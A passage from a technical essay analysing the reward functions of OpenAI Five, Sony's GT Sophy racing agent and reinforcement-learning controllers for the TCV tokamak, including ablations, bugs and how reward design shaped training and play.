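Even here the losses and gains do not cancel exactly, because OpenAI's rule leaves out the discount factor in the shaping formula. Suppose a hero loses the first half of its health and recovers it three minutes later. With a discount factor of 0.9993, a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% of its full value. The hero loses 0.56 immediately, and the later recovery is worth only about 0.21 at that point, so the net loss is about 0.35. A true potential would have made the net loss zero. The difference gives the agent a mild preference for staying healthy in addition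 to the goal of winning, which is probably harmless and perhaps what the designers wanted.

The reward for gold is a clearer departure. The agent receives 0.006 for each unit gained and no penalty for spending or losing it. If a hero loses 100 gold and then earns 100 more, it has the same amount as before, but the agent has received a reward of 0.6. The bonus that led the simulated bicycle to ride in circles had the same flaw. The design is still defensible, because gold is useful only when players spend it, and a reward that fell with every purchase would have penalized the agent for buying items unless the designers had also scored everything the hero owned.

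Experience only accumulates, so no such loop arises. But a true potential would also require deducting the reward for experience when the game ends, and this reward function doesn't do that. The rewards and penalties for single events, such as denies, deaths and the Aegis, are never offset either. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on this table would play to win rather than to collect the intermediate rewards.

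### Subtracting the other team's rewards

OpenAI then adjusted the raw rewards in three ways. First, it subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that the rewards of all ten heroes always add up to zero. For example, if team A's heroes receive a total of 3 in one step and team B's receive a total of 1, B's average is 0.2, so each of A's five heroes loses 0.2 and A's total falls to 2. A's average is 0.6, so each of B's heroes loses 0.6 and B's total falls to −2.

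OpenAI explains in its June post that the subtraction prevents the agents from finding positive-sum situations. An agent that trains against itself could otherwise discover that both sides do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. After the subtraction, two teams that collect gold equally fast get no net reward for it. The designers also did not need separate rows for protecting a tower, because every reward for an attack is automatically a penalty for failing to defend against one.

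The subtraction removes the incentive for the two sides to cooperate, but a team still earns reward by collecting more gold than its opponents, whether or not the extra gold helps it win.

### Shrinking the rewards over the game

Heroes become much more powerful during a game, and one who struggled to kill a single creep at the beginning may later kill several at a stroke. Late play therefore produces more reward, positive and negative, and Berner and colleagues found that training would otherwise concentrate on it and neglect the opening. They multiplied rewards by

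0.6^(T/10 min),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.216 after thirty and about 0.10 after forty-five. A thousand gold, worth 6 at the very start, is worth about 1.30 at half an hour.

In the final version, this factor applies to every reward except the one for winning or losing, and that exception matters more than most of the numbers in the table.

### Team spirit

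The last adjustment decides how far the heroes share their rewards. If ρ is what a hero earned itself and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ, which OpenAI calls team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at 1 all five receive the same.

If a hero dies and loses 1 while nothing happens to its four teammates, the team's average reward is −0.2. With team spirit τ at 0.3, the dead hero gets −0.76 and each of the others gets −0.06. With τ at 1, all five get −0.2. The total is −1 in both cases, so team spirit changes how the loss is divided among the heroes but not its size. The designers wanted τ = 1 in the end because Dota is a team game. They began lower because a hero can more easily learn which of its actions brought a reward when its teammates' rewards are not mixed into its own.

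Every hero receives the full amount of a reward marked "whole team", whatever the value of τ. Each hero therefore loses 2 when the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop, dies. Once τ reaches 1, this is ten times what each hero loses through the table's entry for a teammate's death. A designer is unlikely to guess that ratio from the table, which lists the penalties as −2 for the courier and −1 for a hero. The ratio somewhat overstates the courier's relative weight, because a dying hero also loses its health score and gives gold and experience to the enemy.

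The published accounts all describe τ rising during training, but they give different figures. In June 2018 OpenAI gave a range of 0 to 1, while the 2018 description of the weights gives 0.2 to 0.97 and Berner and colleagues give 0.3 to 1.0. Early on, the team also tried drawing τ at random for each game from a list of four values, but soon decided that this was not helping and stopped.

### What changed between 2018 and 2019

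The two tables looked more different in their original form than they do above. The 2018 description scores a standing building as its weight × (1 + 2h), where h is the fraction of health it has left, so a third-tier tower with a weight of 1.5 is worth 4.5 when intact and 1.5 when about to fall. The 2019 table lists the tower at 4.5, of which two-thirds is awarded as it loses health and one-third when it falls. The two versions give the same reward for this and every other tower, the shrines and the barracks.

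The lane penalty may not have changed either. To make heroes explore, this term penalized them for leaving the lanes the training system had assigned them. The 2018 figure of −0.02 has no unit, but if it applied to each action, then at 7.5 actions per second it equals the −0.15 per second in the later table.

Three rows are new, covering the Aegis, the loss of a courier and gold spent. The Aegis, an item that brings its owner back to life once, comes from a powerful creature named Roshan, which OpenAI left out of the game in June and had added by July. Up to early August each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the team then switched to a single courier per side, which could die, so a penalty for losing it had no use before then. Both additions followed changes to the game that OpenAI, not Valve, made by lifting its own restrictions.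 No similar change obviously explains the small reward for spending gold.

The reward for a deny fell from 0.2 to 0.15, and the last-hit reward changed sign. In 2018 it was +0.16, with a note that it supplements the gold and experience that a last hit brings. In 2019 it was −0.16, with a note that the rewards for gold and experience are already so large that the deduction is needed to bring the total down to about 0.4. A real change seems more likely than a misprint, since each sign fits the explanation printed with it.

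If so, the change was substantial. With the other rewards unchanged, a last hit that earns a total of 0.4 under the new sign would have earned 0.72 under the old one. For a hero who takes a hundred last hits in a game, the difference adds up to 32 before the time factor shrinks it, while the full reward for winning is 10.

The largest difference does not appear in the table at all. In both versions a victory brings 10 before any shrinking: 5 for the ancient's lost health and 5 for its fall and the win. But the 2018 description multiplies all rewards by 0.6^(T/10 min), and the 2019 description spares the win. Suppose that a team destroys the ancient at the thirtieth minute, and that all the damage to it comes at the end. On the first description the victory is worth

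10 × 0.216 = 2.16,

and on the second it is worth

5 + 5 × 0.216 = 6.08.

Neither description contains these totals, which follow from multiplying out the published weights. At 45 minutes the same sum gives about 1.0 and 5.5.

Under the 2018 description, a victory is worth about 2.2 third-tier towers at any point in the game, because the factor shrinks both rewards by the same proportion. It affects the agent's choices only as a slightly lower discount factor would. Under the 2019 description, a victory is worth 6.3 such towers at thirty minutes and about 12 at forty-five, so winning counts for more relative to other rewards as the game goes on. The earlier text may have been loosely worded, and the code may always have exempted the win from the factor. If the code did change, this edit altered the agent's incentives more than the three new rows did, but comparing only the weights would not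 reveal it.

Berner and colleagues also raised the discount factor, γ, during the run. They express it as a horizon, the length of a step in seconds divided by 1 − γ, which is roughly how far ahead the agent takes rewards into account. The horizon went from 60 seconds to 840. A reward of 5 for winning ten minutes later has a discounted value of about 0.0002 with the 60-second horizon and about 2.4 with the 840-second one. A hundred gold at the start of the game is worth 0.6, which is far more than the win's discounted value at 60 seconds but only about a quarter of its value at 840.

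OpenAI planned to increase both the horizon and team spirit, as it described in June 2018, but it did not plan all of the timing. Berner and colleagues write that they changed such settings when improvement levelled off, and that they kept some experimental changes and reversed others. The list of events and most of the weights were fixed in a loose sense, since nearly all of them are identical in the two tables. But how the agent should have traded gold now against victory later changed a great deal. The two tables also cannot show any edit that the team made after the first and withdrew before the second.

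### Surgery

According to OpenAI, the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota by April 2019. The game, the agent's inputs and the network itself kept changing during training. Developers usually respond to such changes by discarding the trained network and starting again, and OpenAI's August 2018 post says the team had done this for major revisions. For the long training run, the team developed methods, which it called "surgery", for keeping a trained network through such changes without losing skill.

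Surgery aims to make the new network behave exactly like the old one at first. Suppose a unit computes 2a + 3b from two observations, a and b, and the team wants to add a third, c, such as the time until certain creeps next appear. Surgery replaces the unit with one that computes 2a + 3b + 0c. The output is always the same as before, so the agent plays as well as it did, and training can then change the zero if c proves useful.

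New weights cannot always start at zero. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the layer that carries the network's memory from one step to the next. If the new memory units had all started with zero weights, they would have stayed identical to one another. The team therefore gave them small random weights, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

In another operation, the team copied the part of the network that decided both where the agent walked and where it placed wards, which are items that reveal part of the map. With one output for both decisions, the agent had often dropped wards in the direction it was heading. The two copies were identical at first but could then be trained to behave differently.

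Changes to the rules or available actions had to be made more gradually. Where it could, the team introduced them in a small share of training games and slowly raised the share to 100%. If the agent's skill rating dropped, the team went back and raised the share more slowly. The team had learned to do this from its experience with buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero at once. When the team let the network decide when to buy back, without a transition, the network decided badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buybacks.

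*Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) describes a way to automate the choice of which weights to keep when a network is changed. The program traces which input features reach each weight in the old and new networks, then compares the results. It can copy weights whose inputs are the same, even if they have moved, and only the rest start afresh. In a test that added twelve new features per hero to the network that played OG, the program transferred 98.68% of the parameters.

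Surgery appears to have saved a lot of time. A later run from scratch under the final set-up took about two months. Raiman and colleagues multiply this by twenty major surgeries and get 40 months, compared with the ten that the project took. Berner and colleagues make the same calculation but call it naive, since without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes. The number of surgeries is also approximate. Raiman and colleagues give both 18 and 20 major surgeries, while Berner and colleagues give over twenty but list only fifteen dated entries after the start, some of them with several changes each. Since even the major changes were recorded unevenly, it is not surprising that there is no record of changes in the reward weights.

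The reward is technically the easiest thing to change. The network keeps its shape, so the team can keep the existing weights and resume training with the new reward. But any change of reward makes the agent's estimates of future reward wrong. Small edits are preferable because OpenAI Five makes these estimates with the same network that chooses its actions, and large corrections would also disturb layers it needs for playing.

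The time needed for testing also favored small edits to the reward. To find out whether a substantially different reward would have been better, the team would have needed a fresh run of about two months, and the purpose of surgery was to avoid such runs. Without one, the team could learn only whether an edited reward improved an agent that had already trained for months on the previous reward. That test suits a small change, such as lowering the reward for a deny from 0.2 to 0.15, but it is a poor way to judge a different list of rewarded events, because the agent would start with habits from the old one.

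## OpenAI Five: what the reward did to training and play

The OpenAI team lacked the resources to train a second full-size agent on a different reward only to test its effect. It ran smaller experiments, called ablations, that removed or changed one part of the reward, and it also found some revealing results by accident. The team rated agents by the games they won, because comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a measure that does not depend on the reward.

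The rating system, TrueSkill, resembles the Elo system in chess. The difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Berner and colleagues gave an agent that acts at random a rating of 0, and on their scale a lead of about 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. They rated each new version by playing it against agents of similar strength from a pool of 83. The best agent in the pool, rated 254, was the version that beat the world champions. A scripted agent that can beat beginners but not amateurs has a rating of 100 in one part of the paper and about 105 in another. Four training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so a gap of that size between two single runs means little.

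### Training only on wins and losses

The most drastic ablation removed all the intermediate rewards and left only the one for the result of the game. Berner and colleagues were surprised that the agent still reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat the scripted agent. But it learned far more slowly than a comparison agent trained with the shaped reward.

The robot in the maze of twenty turns would have learned nothing from such a sparse reward, but OpenAI Five could learn from it by playing against itself. Every finished game has a winner, however badly both sides play, so training has both a win and a loss to learn from, starting with the first game. The hard part is working out which of about 20,000 actions produced the win. A project whose agent has no opponent and must reach a distant goal alone can't count on having this early signal.

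The ablation also lengthened the time horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. This was sensible, because with a horizon of 180 seconds, a win half an hour away has less than a ten-thousandth of its full value, and an agent rewarded only for winning would have had almost nothing to learn from in the opening. With a one-hour horizon, the same win keeps about 60% of its value. But a longer horizon also makes each return depend on many more actions and chance events, which can slow learning, so some of the slowness may come from the horizon and not from the missing rewards. The paper doesn't include an agent trained from scratch with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

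Berner and colleagues watched the win-only agent's games and judged that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. This would be expected if actions close to the result are the easiest to connect with it. It also suggests that the intermediate rewards helped mostly in the opening, though the evidence is an informal impression of a single experiment.

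The team had tried the same idea earlier in the one-against-one game. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while midway through. It reached a rating of 70, which OpenAI described as semi-professional level, against 90 for its best one-against-one agent. These ratings can't be compared with the five-player rating of 155, because they come from a different game and different opponents. The test was also loosely controlled, since OpenAI compared the agent with the best it had ever trained and did not describe a run that differed only in the reward.

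In an online discussion of that result, the pseudonymous writer gwern suggested that shaping might not be particularly necessary, and that OpenAI could sensibly leave such simplifications until the end of the project. Another participant expected the five-player game to be intractable without shaping. The later ablation contradicted that prediction, at least up to the level of a decent agent. It gives gwern's suggestion only limited support, because training without shaping was much slower. At a tenth of the speed, a two-month training run would take 20 months, and a project might well be abandoned before then.

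The five-player ablation came too late to influence the choice of reward. In April 2019, shortly after the match against the world champions, a team member called nadipity told players on Reddit that the team had tried win-only rewards in the one-against-one game, with some success, but not yet with five players. The long training run was then in its last days, and the team had used a shaped reward throughout without knowing how the main alternative would perform with five players.

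An accidental result from 2018 suggests that some intermediate rewards only save time. The one-against-one agent had learned creep blocking with the help of a special reward. A team member then left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and OpenAI reports that when he came back, the agent had learned to block creeps without any such reward. Two-player teams may differ from single players in other ways, but the result shows that the special reward wasn't necessary.

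### Sharing rewards and keeping heroes apart

OpenAI ran a separate ablation on team spirit, the setting that controls how far heroes share their rewards. It trained agents with different fixed values and counted how many updates each needed to reach a given rating. A value of 0 worked best at the start of training, up to a rating of about 125, but 0.5 was best for reaching ratings of 150 and 175.

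This supports the decision to start low and raise the value during training, but it doesn't show where the value should end up. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, but their experiments stopped well before that stage. They covered roughly the first week of training, at about an eighth of the scale of the later run from scratch.

Berner and colleagues introduced the lane-assignment penalty after the agents developed a preference for walking down a single lane as a group of five and fighting whoever came their way. The team considered this a trap, because it brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. They drew each hero's assigned lanes at random in every training game. In the June 2018 version, the penalty stopped at a randomly chosen time during the game.

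Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments and found little difference. They concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary.

The original observation may still have been correct. The trap was a preference for quick rewards over slower ones, which weakens as the horizon grows. The long run started with a horizon of 60 seconds, while the ablations normally used 180. The longer horizon may already have solved the problem the penalty was meant to solve. No experiment tested this explanation, but it illustrates how a correction can stay in a reward function after the reason for it has gone. The penalty seems to have done no harm, and the team learned that it was unnecessary only by removing it.

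### More wins for about the same reward

A debugging session gave the clearest sign of a gap between the reward and winning. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the original.

The parameters were left over from the abandoned attempt to draw team spirit at random for each game. The agent had received the current value as 128 learned numbers, with one set for each of the four possible values. When the team gave up the idea, it couldn't easily remove this input, so it fixed the input to one of the four sets. The numbers were then the same in every situation and carried no information about the game. Training could still adjust them, but months of training had not brought them to zero.

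Berner and colleagues believe that training missed the improvement because the change raised the win rate but left the shaped reward, which training optimized, about the same.

The published weights show how this could happen. After the subtraction of the other team's rewards, each hero gets 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, leaving aside the payment for the ancient's health. Raising the win rate from 50% to 55% therefore adds an average of

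0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5

per hero per game. A hero gets the same 0.5 for about 83 gold at the start of the game. If the altered agent won slightly more often but fell behind its opponents by that much early gold, the two effects would cancel. Discounting makes the 0.5 smaller still when the win is far away.

The team did not test this explanation separately, so it remains a belief. When the team changed the same parameters in random directions, the agent always got worse. The explanation doesn't address why zero should be different, and nobody knows the reason.

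The missed improvement was small. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a little over one point of TrueSkill, less than the usual difference between two identical training runs. But the team found it by luck, in one small part of a network with more than 150 million parameters. The team did not search systematically for other changes that would have won more games without earning more reward, so the total effect of the gap between reward and winning is unknown.

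In a separate experiment, the team took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with longer ones. Win rates against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest tested, which were between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. This result fits the idea that the agent was giving winning too little weight, because a longer horizon raises the value of a distant win. But it also raises the value of distant gold and towers, so the agent may simply have become better at planning for those intermediate rewards.

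### A penalty for reaching level 25

The reward function could also contain an outright mistake without anyone noticing. In June 2018 OpenAI disclosed several bugs in the code behind the agent that had beaten amateur teams. One of them gave the agent a large negative reward when a hero reached level 25, which was then the highest level.

The agent beat good players even though its reward function contained a serious error. That is not enough to conclude that reward functions tolerate errors well, because it is hard to say how much harm this one did. OpenAI compared the faulty code with a version that fixed several bugs at once, including rare crashes during training. The corrected version learned faster, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the penalty.

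The penalty may also have applied too rarely to do much damage, despite its size, because heroes usually reach level 25 late in a long game. The four games that Berner and colleagues list for 6 June 2018, all wins, lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. Two months later, OpenAI Five lost to professional teams at a major tournament in games of about 46 and 52 minutes. OpenAI had found the bug by then, but if it hadn't, the penalty would have been most likely to matter in long games like these, against the strongest opponents.

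gwern drew a less comforting lesson and called the episode "troubling from a safety perspective", because a system can reach human-level performance despite serious errors in its code. This reading needs much less evidence. It doesn't depend on how much the penalty cost, only on the fact that the agent's victories failed to reveal it. OpenAI made the same point, remarking that it is possible to beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

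The two readings are compatible, and the first partly explains the second, because an error that does little harm to results is hard to discover from them. The episode involved one kind of error, at one level of skill, in an agent that probably incurred the penalty only occasionally, so it can't support the general claim that errors in a reward are harmless.

### Playing style

A reward that produces a winning agent may also influence how the agent wins. Berner and colleagues say that their agent's playing style was "likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but that the style is difficult to analyse rigorously. Most of the evidence is comments from people who watched or played against OpenAI Five.

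Early in the long run, the agent preferred large group fights to building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later it learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind, and to concentrate them in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The final version still moved heroes around the map more often than human players do, was readier to attack with a badly injured hero when the risk was worth taking, and used up items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save.

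The reward table seems to explain some of these habits. In June 2018, OpenAI noticed that its agent gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, who normally leave most of it to their teammates. When team spirit is low, a support hero has little reason to leave gold to teammates. When team spirit is 1, a hero's reward is the same whichever teammate collects the gold, and the later agent did concentrate resources in its strongest heroes.

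The timing fits less well than it first appears. Team spirit had already risen during the training of the June version, so that agent may not have been very selfish when people watched it. Between June 2018 and April 2019, the team also changed the network, the horizon and the game, and the agent became much more skilled. Any of these could have changed how it shared resources.

In other cases, the agent's style differed from what the table would suggest. The 2018 reward function specifically rewarded last hits, yet a professional commentator judged the agent's last-hitting to be about average for a Dota player. The final agent was bolder than people when a hero was close to death, even though the health reward falls most steeply at that point. The gains from taking a risk can outweigh the penalty.

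The link between reward and play is more direct for barracks. Each lane has one barracks for creeps that fight at close range (melee creeps) and one for creeps that shoot. In the April 2019 discussion that nadipity hosted, another team member listed things the agent had found unexpectedly hard to learn, including destroying the melee barracks first. The reward table pays 6 for either building, so nothing in the intermediate rewards would have taught the agent to prefer one. But he also said that some items on his list were probably due to bugs or other mistakes by the team, and he allowed a small chance that humans were wrong to prefer the melee barracks.

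Players in that discussion asked about the agent's best-known habit, pushing towards the enemy base with all five heroes together. Team members replied that they had not explicitly encoded this strategy. One attributed it to the agent's exceptional coordination in team fights, which made the push more dangerous than when human players do it. That explanation does not involve the reward. The win-only agent also learned to coordinate fights, which weakly supports the explanation.

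To find out how the shaped reward affected play, the team would have had to train agents on different shaped rewards until they were equally strong, then compare how they played. Comparing the final agent with the one rewarded only for winning is a poor substitute, because the win-only agent was much weaker and had a different horizon. Differences in style between a weak agent and a strong one may come from skill alone.

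### The order of changes and the run from scratch

After the match against the world champions, the team trained from scratch for two months under the final set-up, in a run it called Rerun. Rerun exposed a problem with the Divine Rapier that the first run had not shown. The Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and either side can then pick it up.

As the agents in Rerun began to use Rapiers, both their reward and their TrueSkill rating fell. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the rating continued to improve. Because the reward fell along with the rating, the problem was that something was preventing the agents from learning, rather than reward hacking.

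Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of changes made the difference. In the original run, they added the Rapier in November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1. In Rerun, the item was available from the beginning, while team spirit started at 0.3 and never went above 0.8. If a teammate picks up a fallen Rapier, the gold and experience earned with it go to a different hero. When team spirit is low, this makes each hero's future reward harder to predict, and unreliable predictions can stall or reverse the agent's progress. When team spirit is 1, a transfer within the team doesn't change how the reward is divided, although a transfer to the enemy still matters.

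Nobody tested this explanation by raising team spirit to 1 and then introducing the Rapier in Rerun. If it is right, two projects could use the same reward table and get different results because they introduced the same item at different points in training, so a published list of reward weights would not be enough to reproduce either project.

Without the long history of changes, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, using roughly a fifth of the computing that the original run used to train the network. The team stopped the run at that point, although it was still improving.

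Rerun's 98% win rate against the original agent isn't evidence about the reward, because Rerun used the final reward function and didn't compare it with a different one. Rerun differed from the original run in nearly everything else that had changed along the way. It had the large network and the full set of observations from the start, trained only on the final version of the game, and followed a simpler schedule of settings. The original agent had trained through all the earlier versions, including any earlier reward weights. Habits formed under those weights may have held it back, but so may habits formed with a smaller network or under old game rules, and the win rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

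Rerun shows that the final reward table could train a very strong agent from scratch, without anyone adjusting the reward weights in response to the agent's mistakes. It also shows that some of the original settings were unnecessary, because the agent surpassed its predecessor with team spirit at 0.8 and a horizon of 360 seconds, before reaching the planned final values of 1 and 840 seconds.

### What "worked fairly well" can mean

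The project succeeded by the task metric. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, and over four days in April 2019 it won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Berner and colleagues counted the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned as wins, but the agent still won about 99% of the rest. Any flaws in the reward did not prevent play at this level in the restricted version of the game.

OpenAI Five's level of play reflects the whole system, including an enormous amount of computing. A worse reward might have reached the same level with more training, and a better one might have reached it in half the time. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they set many details, even some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because full ablations were too expensive. They also say that the intermediate rewards were important for successful training. The win-only ablation supports the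 claim that these rewards sped up training, but it doesn't show whether an agent without them would eventually have become as strong.

The team published a separate ablation for only one row of the reward table, the lane penalty, which made little difference. It published no run with, for example, half the reward for gold or twice the reward for towers. A small-scale run took about a week, so the team could have tested a few such changes early in training, as it did for team spirit. These tests would have shown whether many other plausible tables would have worked about as well as the one the team chose from its knowledge of the game. They would not have settled which reward was best for a champion-level agent, since the best value of team spirit had already changed by the time the small agents reached a rating of 150.

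## Reports from other projects: racing, fusion, a health trial and language models

OpenAI's Dota team changed its reward only slightly, partly because properly testing a different one would have taken about two months. A team that can train a new agent in days has less reason to keep the same reward, and projects in car racing and nuclear fusion revised theirs repeatedly. Researchers running a dental-health trial had to choose their reward before the trial began. Developers of language models add and reweight rewards between releases.

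Most of the evidence comes from the teams' own reports. These can show that an agent behaved differently after a team changed its reward, but they seldom show that the reward was the cause, because teams usually change several things at once. Teams also rarely publish papers about hand-written rewards that produced nothing useful, so the published cases can't show how often hand-written rewards succeed.

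### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI built GT Sophy to race against the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy's reward function as a weighted sum that the team tuned by hand, with separate weights for each of three tracks. The team based the main terms on earlier research on racing agents and several others on the sport's rules of conduct.

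The main reward term pays out for each metre the agent advances along the track, measured ten times a second. The agent gets no progress reward while it is off the course, and it is penalised for leaving the course, hitting walls and letting its tyres slip sideways. The team tried a constant penalty for every step, which expresses the aim of a fast lap more directly, but the agent did not learn to complete the track, according to a passage from the first draft quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*. With the progress reward, it learned to complete the track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of human players in the comparison data.

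The penalty for leaving the course also made the agents faster. On one track, agents trained without it averaged 115.07 seconds a lap instead of 114.47, and stayed within the track limits on 90% of laps instead of 98%. The penalty grew with the square of the car's speed, so it was nine times as large at 300 km/h as at 100 km/h. At Sarthe, the fastest track, this produced extremely large penalties. There the team made the penalty proportional to speed, which reduced the ratio from nine to three, and doubled it at two difficult chicanes (tight sequences of bends).

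Rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to win, because it would learn to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a collision by passing. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing bonus, proportional to the distance the agent gained on any car within 40 metres in front or 20 metres behind. The agent lost reward at the same rate when it lost ground. They included this penalty to prevent the agent from earning reward by passing the same car repeatedly, the kind of loop that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles.

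The cancellation is incomplete because of discounting, as it was for health in OpenAI Five. GT Sophy's discount factor is 0.9896 per step, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its value. Suppose the agent moves from 10 metres behind a car to 5 metres ahead, and the other car takes the 15 metres back ten seconds later. Before weighting, the bonus is worth

15 − 0.35 × 15 = 9.7.

If the agent instead waits 20 seconds and makes a pass that lasts, the bonus is worth only about 1.9 when it decides to wait. A term for finishing position might make waiting worthwhile, but the reward function doesn't have one.

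The agent did pass too eagerly. Wurman and colleagues report that it takes the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent room to pass back, and that it fights to overtake cars that will soon have to slow down for a penalty. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on automated race cars, noticed three GT Sophy cars duelling in an early race while the rest of the field pulled away. He attributed this to the short time horizon of the passing reward. The arithmetic supports his explanation, but the team published no run with a longer horizon. The agent's inputs also gave it little help with strategy, and the team acknowledged that it could not keep track of individual opponents' weaknesses.

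### Rewarding good manners

Collisions were harder to handle. Racing rules allow a little accidental contact, and human referees, called stewards, use context to decide which collisions deserve a penalty, but the game signals only that two cars have touched. The team tried several ways of inferring blame from the situation and setting the penalty to match. The more accurately it tried to assign blame, the more often stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

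For the final races, the team penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for the kinds that stewards were likely to find unacceptable. This reward describes good driving more crudely, since it penalizes the agent for other drivers' mistakes, yet the agent drove with better manners. Wurman and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that an agent penalized only for collisions it causes can exploit errors in the rules for assigning fault, while penalizing every collision gives it a reason to keep its distance.

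Too large a penalty caused the opposite problem. The team told the referees that an agent trained with one hesitates to pass and will even give up its line to get out of an opponent's way. At Sarthe, raising the general collision penalty made the agent drive very timidly, so the team instead added a narrower penalty there. It applied when the agent hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or was in any collision on a bend except one where an opponent ran into it from behind.

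Ablations support the link between these terms and behaviour. The researchers raced different versions of the agent, in teams of four, against copies of the final version and counted collisions that might have brought a penalty. As they removed parts of the collision penalty from the reward, the agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsporting. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the researchers chose what to remove and compared the agents under the same conditions.

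The same tests also show that an agent's behavior depends heavily on things outside the reward, such as its training opponents. An agent trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers learned to be too aggressive, while one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Either weakening the penalty or choosing the wrong opponents could therefore make an agent too rough.

### Between the two races

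GT Sophy raced four of the world's best players on 2 July 2021 and lost by 86 points to 70. It won a rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. Wurman and colleagues report that between the two events the team improved the training regime, enlarged the network, chose better training opponents and made small modifications to some inputs and rewards. They do not list the reward modifications, so readers cannot link any of them to a particular improvement.

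In its letter to the referees, published in the Nature file, the team gives a fuller diagnosis. In July the agent had been timid near other cars, and at Sarthe it once slowed down and moved aside to let a human pass. It could not use its speed to close on a car 50 to 70 metres ahead, and it started races poorly. The team says it dealt with these faults by adjusting the situations in which the agent practised. It says this change and the larger network also allowed a single policy to be both fast and good in traffic, where previously the team had needed two.

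The team's account suggests that both faults had causes other than the reward, although the unlisted edits may have contributed. An outsider with only the reward table could easily have blamed the reward, because timidity might look like a sign that the collision penalty was too high, and the published passing bonus does not apply to a car 50 metres ahead. The team also declined to claim that the agent's improvement caused the human drivers' harder time in October, and noted that one event proves little statistically. Its firmer evidence of improvement was that the October agents consistently beat the July ones in internal tests.

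The team also changed the reward more often than the two-race story suggests. Asked about tuning, it said it had studied the inputs and reward signals more thoroughly than any other settings. For the crowded start at Sarthe alone, it tried many variations of the reward before test drivers accepted the result. In October it used one policy for the first 2,100 metres of that race and a slightly more competitive one for the rest. Each experiment took 7 to 12 days on 10 to 20 PlayStations. The team usually trained from scratch, so it could test a new reward fairly, without the habits an agent might carry over from an old one.

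The team still had to choose which agent would race, because training produced thousands of saved policies whose skills rose and fell from one to the next. The team filtered them by lap time and collisions, and then a committee studied rankings, plots and videos, ran tournaments and asked test drivers for their impressions. Some of what the team meant by good driving influenced this selection but was never in the reward function, so GT Sophy's conduct on race day is an imperfect measure of how well the reward function captured good driving.

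### Controlling plasma in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes controllers trained for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. Each controller set the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The controllers learned in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further training.

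The designer of each experiment specified the reward using knowledge of the physics and the machine. Targets could include the electric current in the plasma, the plasma's outline, or the positions of the X-points, where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma is zero. For each target, the reward function converted the gap between the target and the simulated value into a score from 0 to 1. It then combined the scores into a single number, with a large negative reward if the plasma entered a forbidden condition.

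Degrave and colleagues advise designers to specify as little as possible, so that the algorithm can find its own way to the goal. When they asked only for a steady position and current, leaving the shape open, the controller settled on a less elongated plasma, which avoids a vertical instability. But they did add a reward term to deal with TCV's power supplies, which sometimes got stuck when a coil's current changed direction. The term discouraged currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage when a current crossed zero. They also used rewards and stopping conditions to keep the controller away from situations that the simulator modelled badly.

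The team settled on one method for building rewards and made minor adjustments to the reward for each new plasma shape. The controllers met the accuracy that the team had set as a reasonable aim. In the basic demonstration, the average error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, against a target of 2 cm.

### Tightening the reward

A year later, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to make the controllers more accurate. They kept the list of objectives and changed how strictly the reward judged each error. Their scoring rule has two settings, a good error g, which earns the full score of 1, and a bad error b, which earns 0.1. For an error x of at least g, the score can be written as

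2 / (1 + 19^((x − g)/(b − g))).

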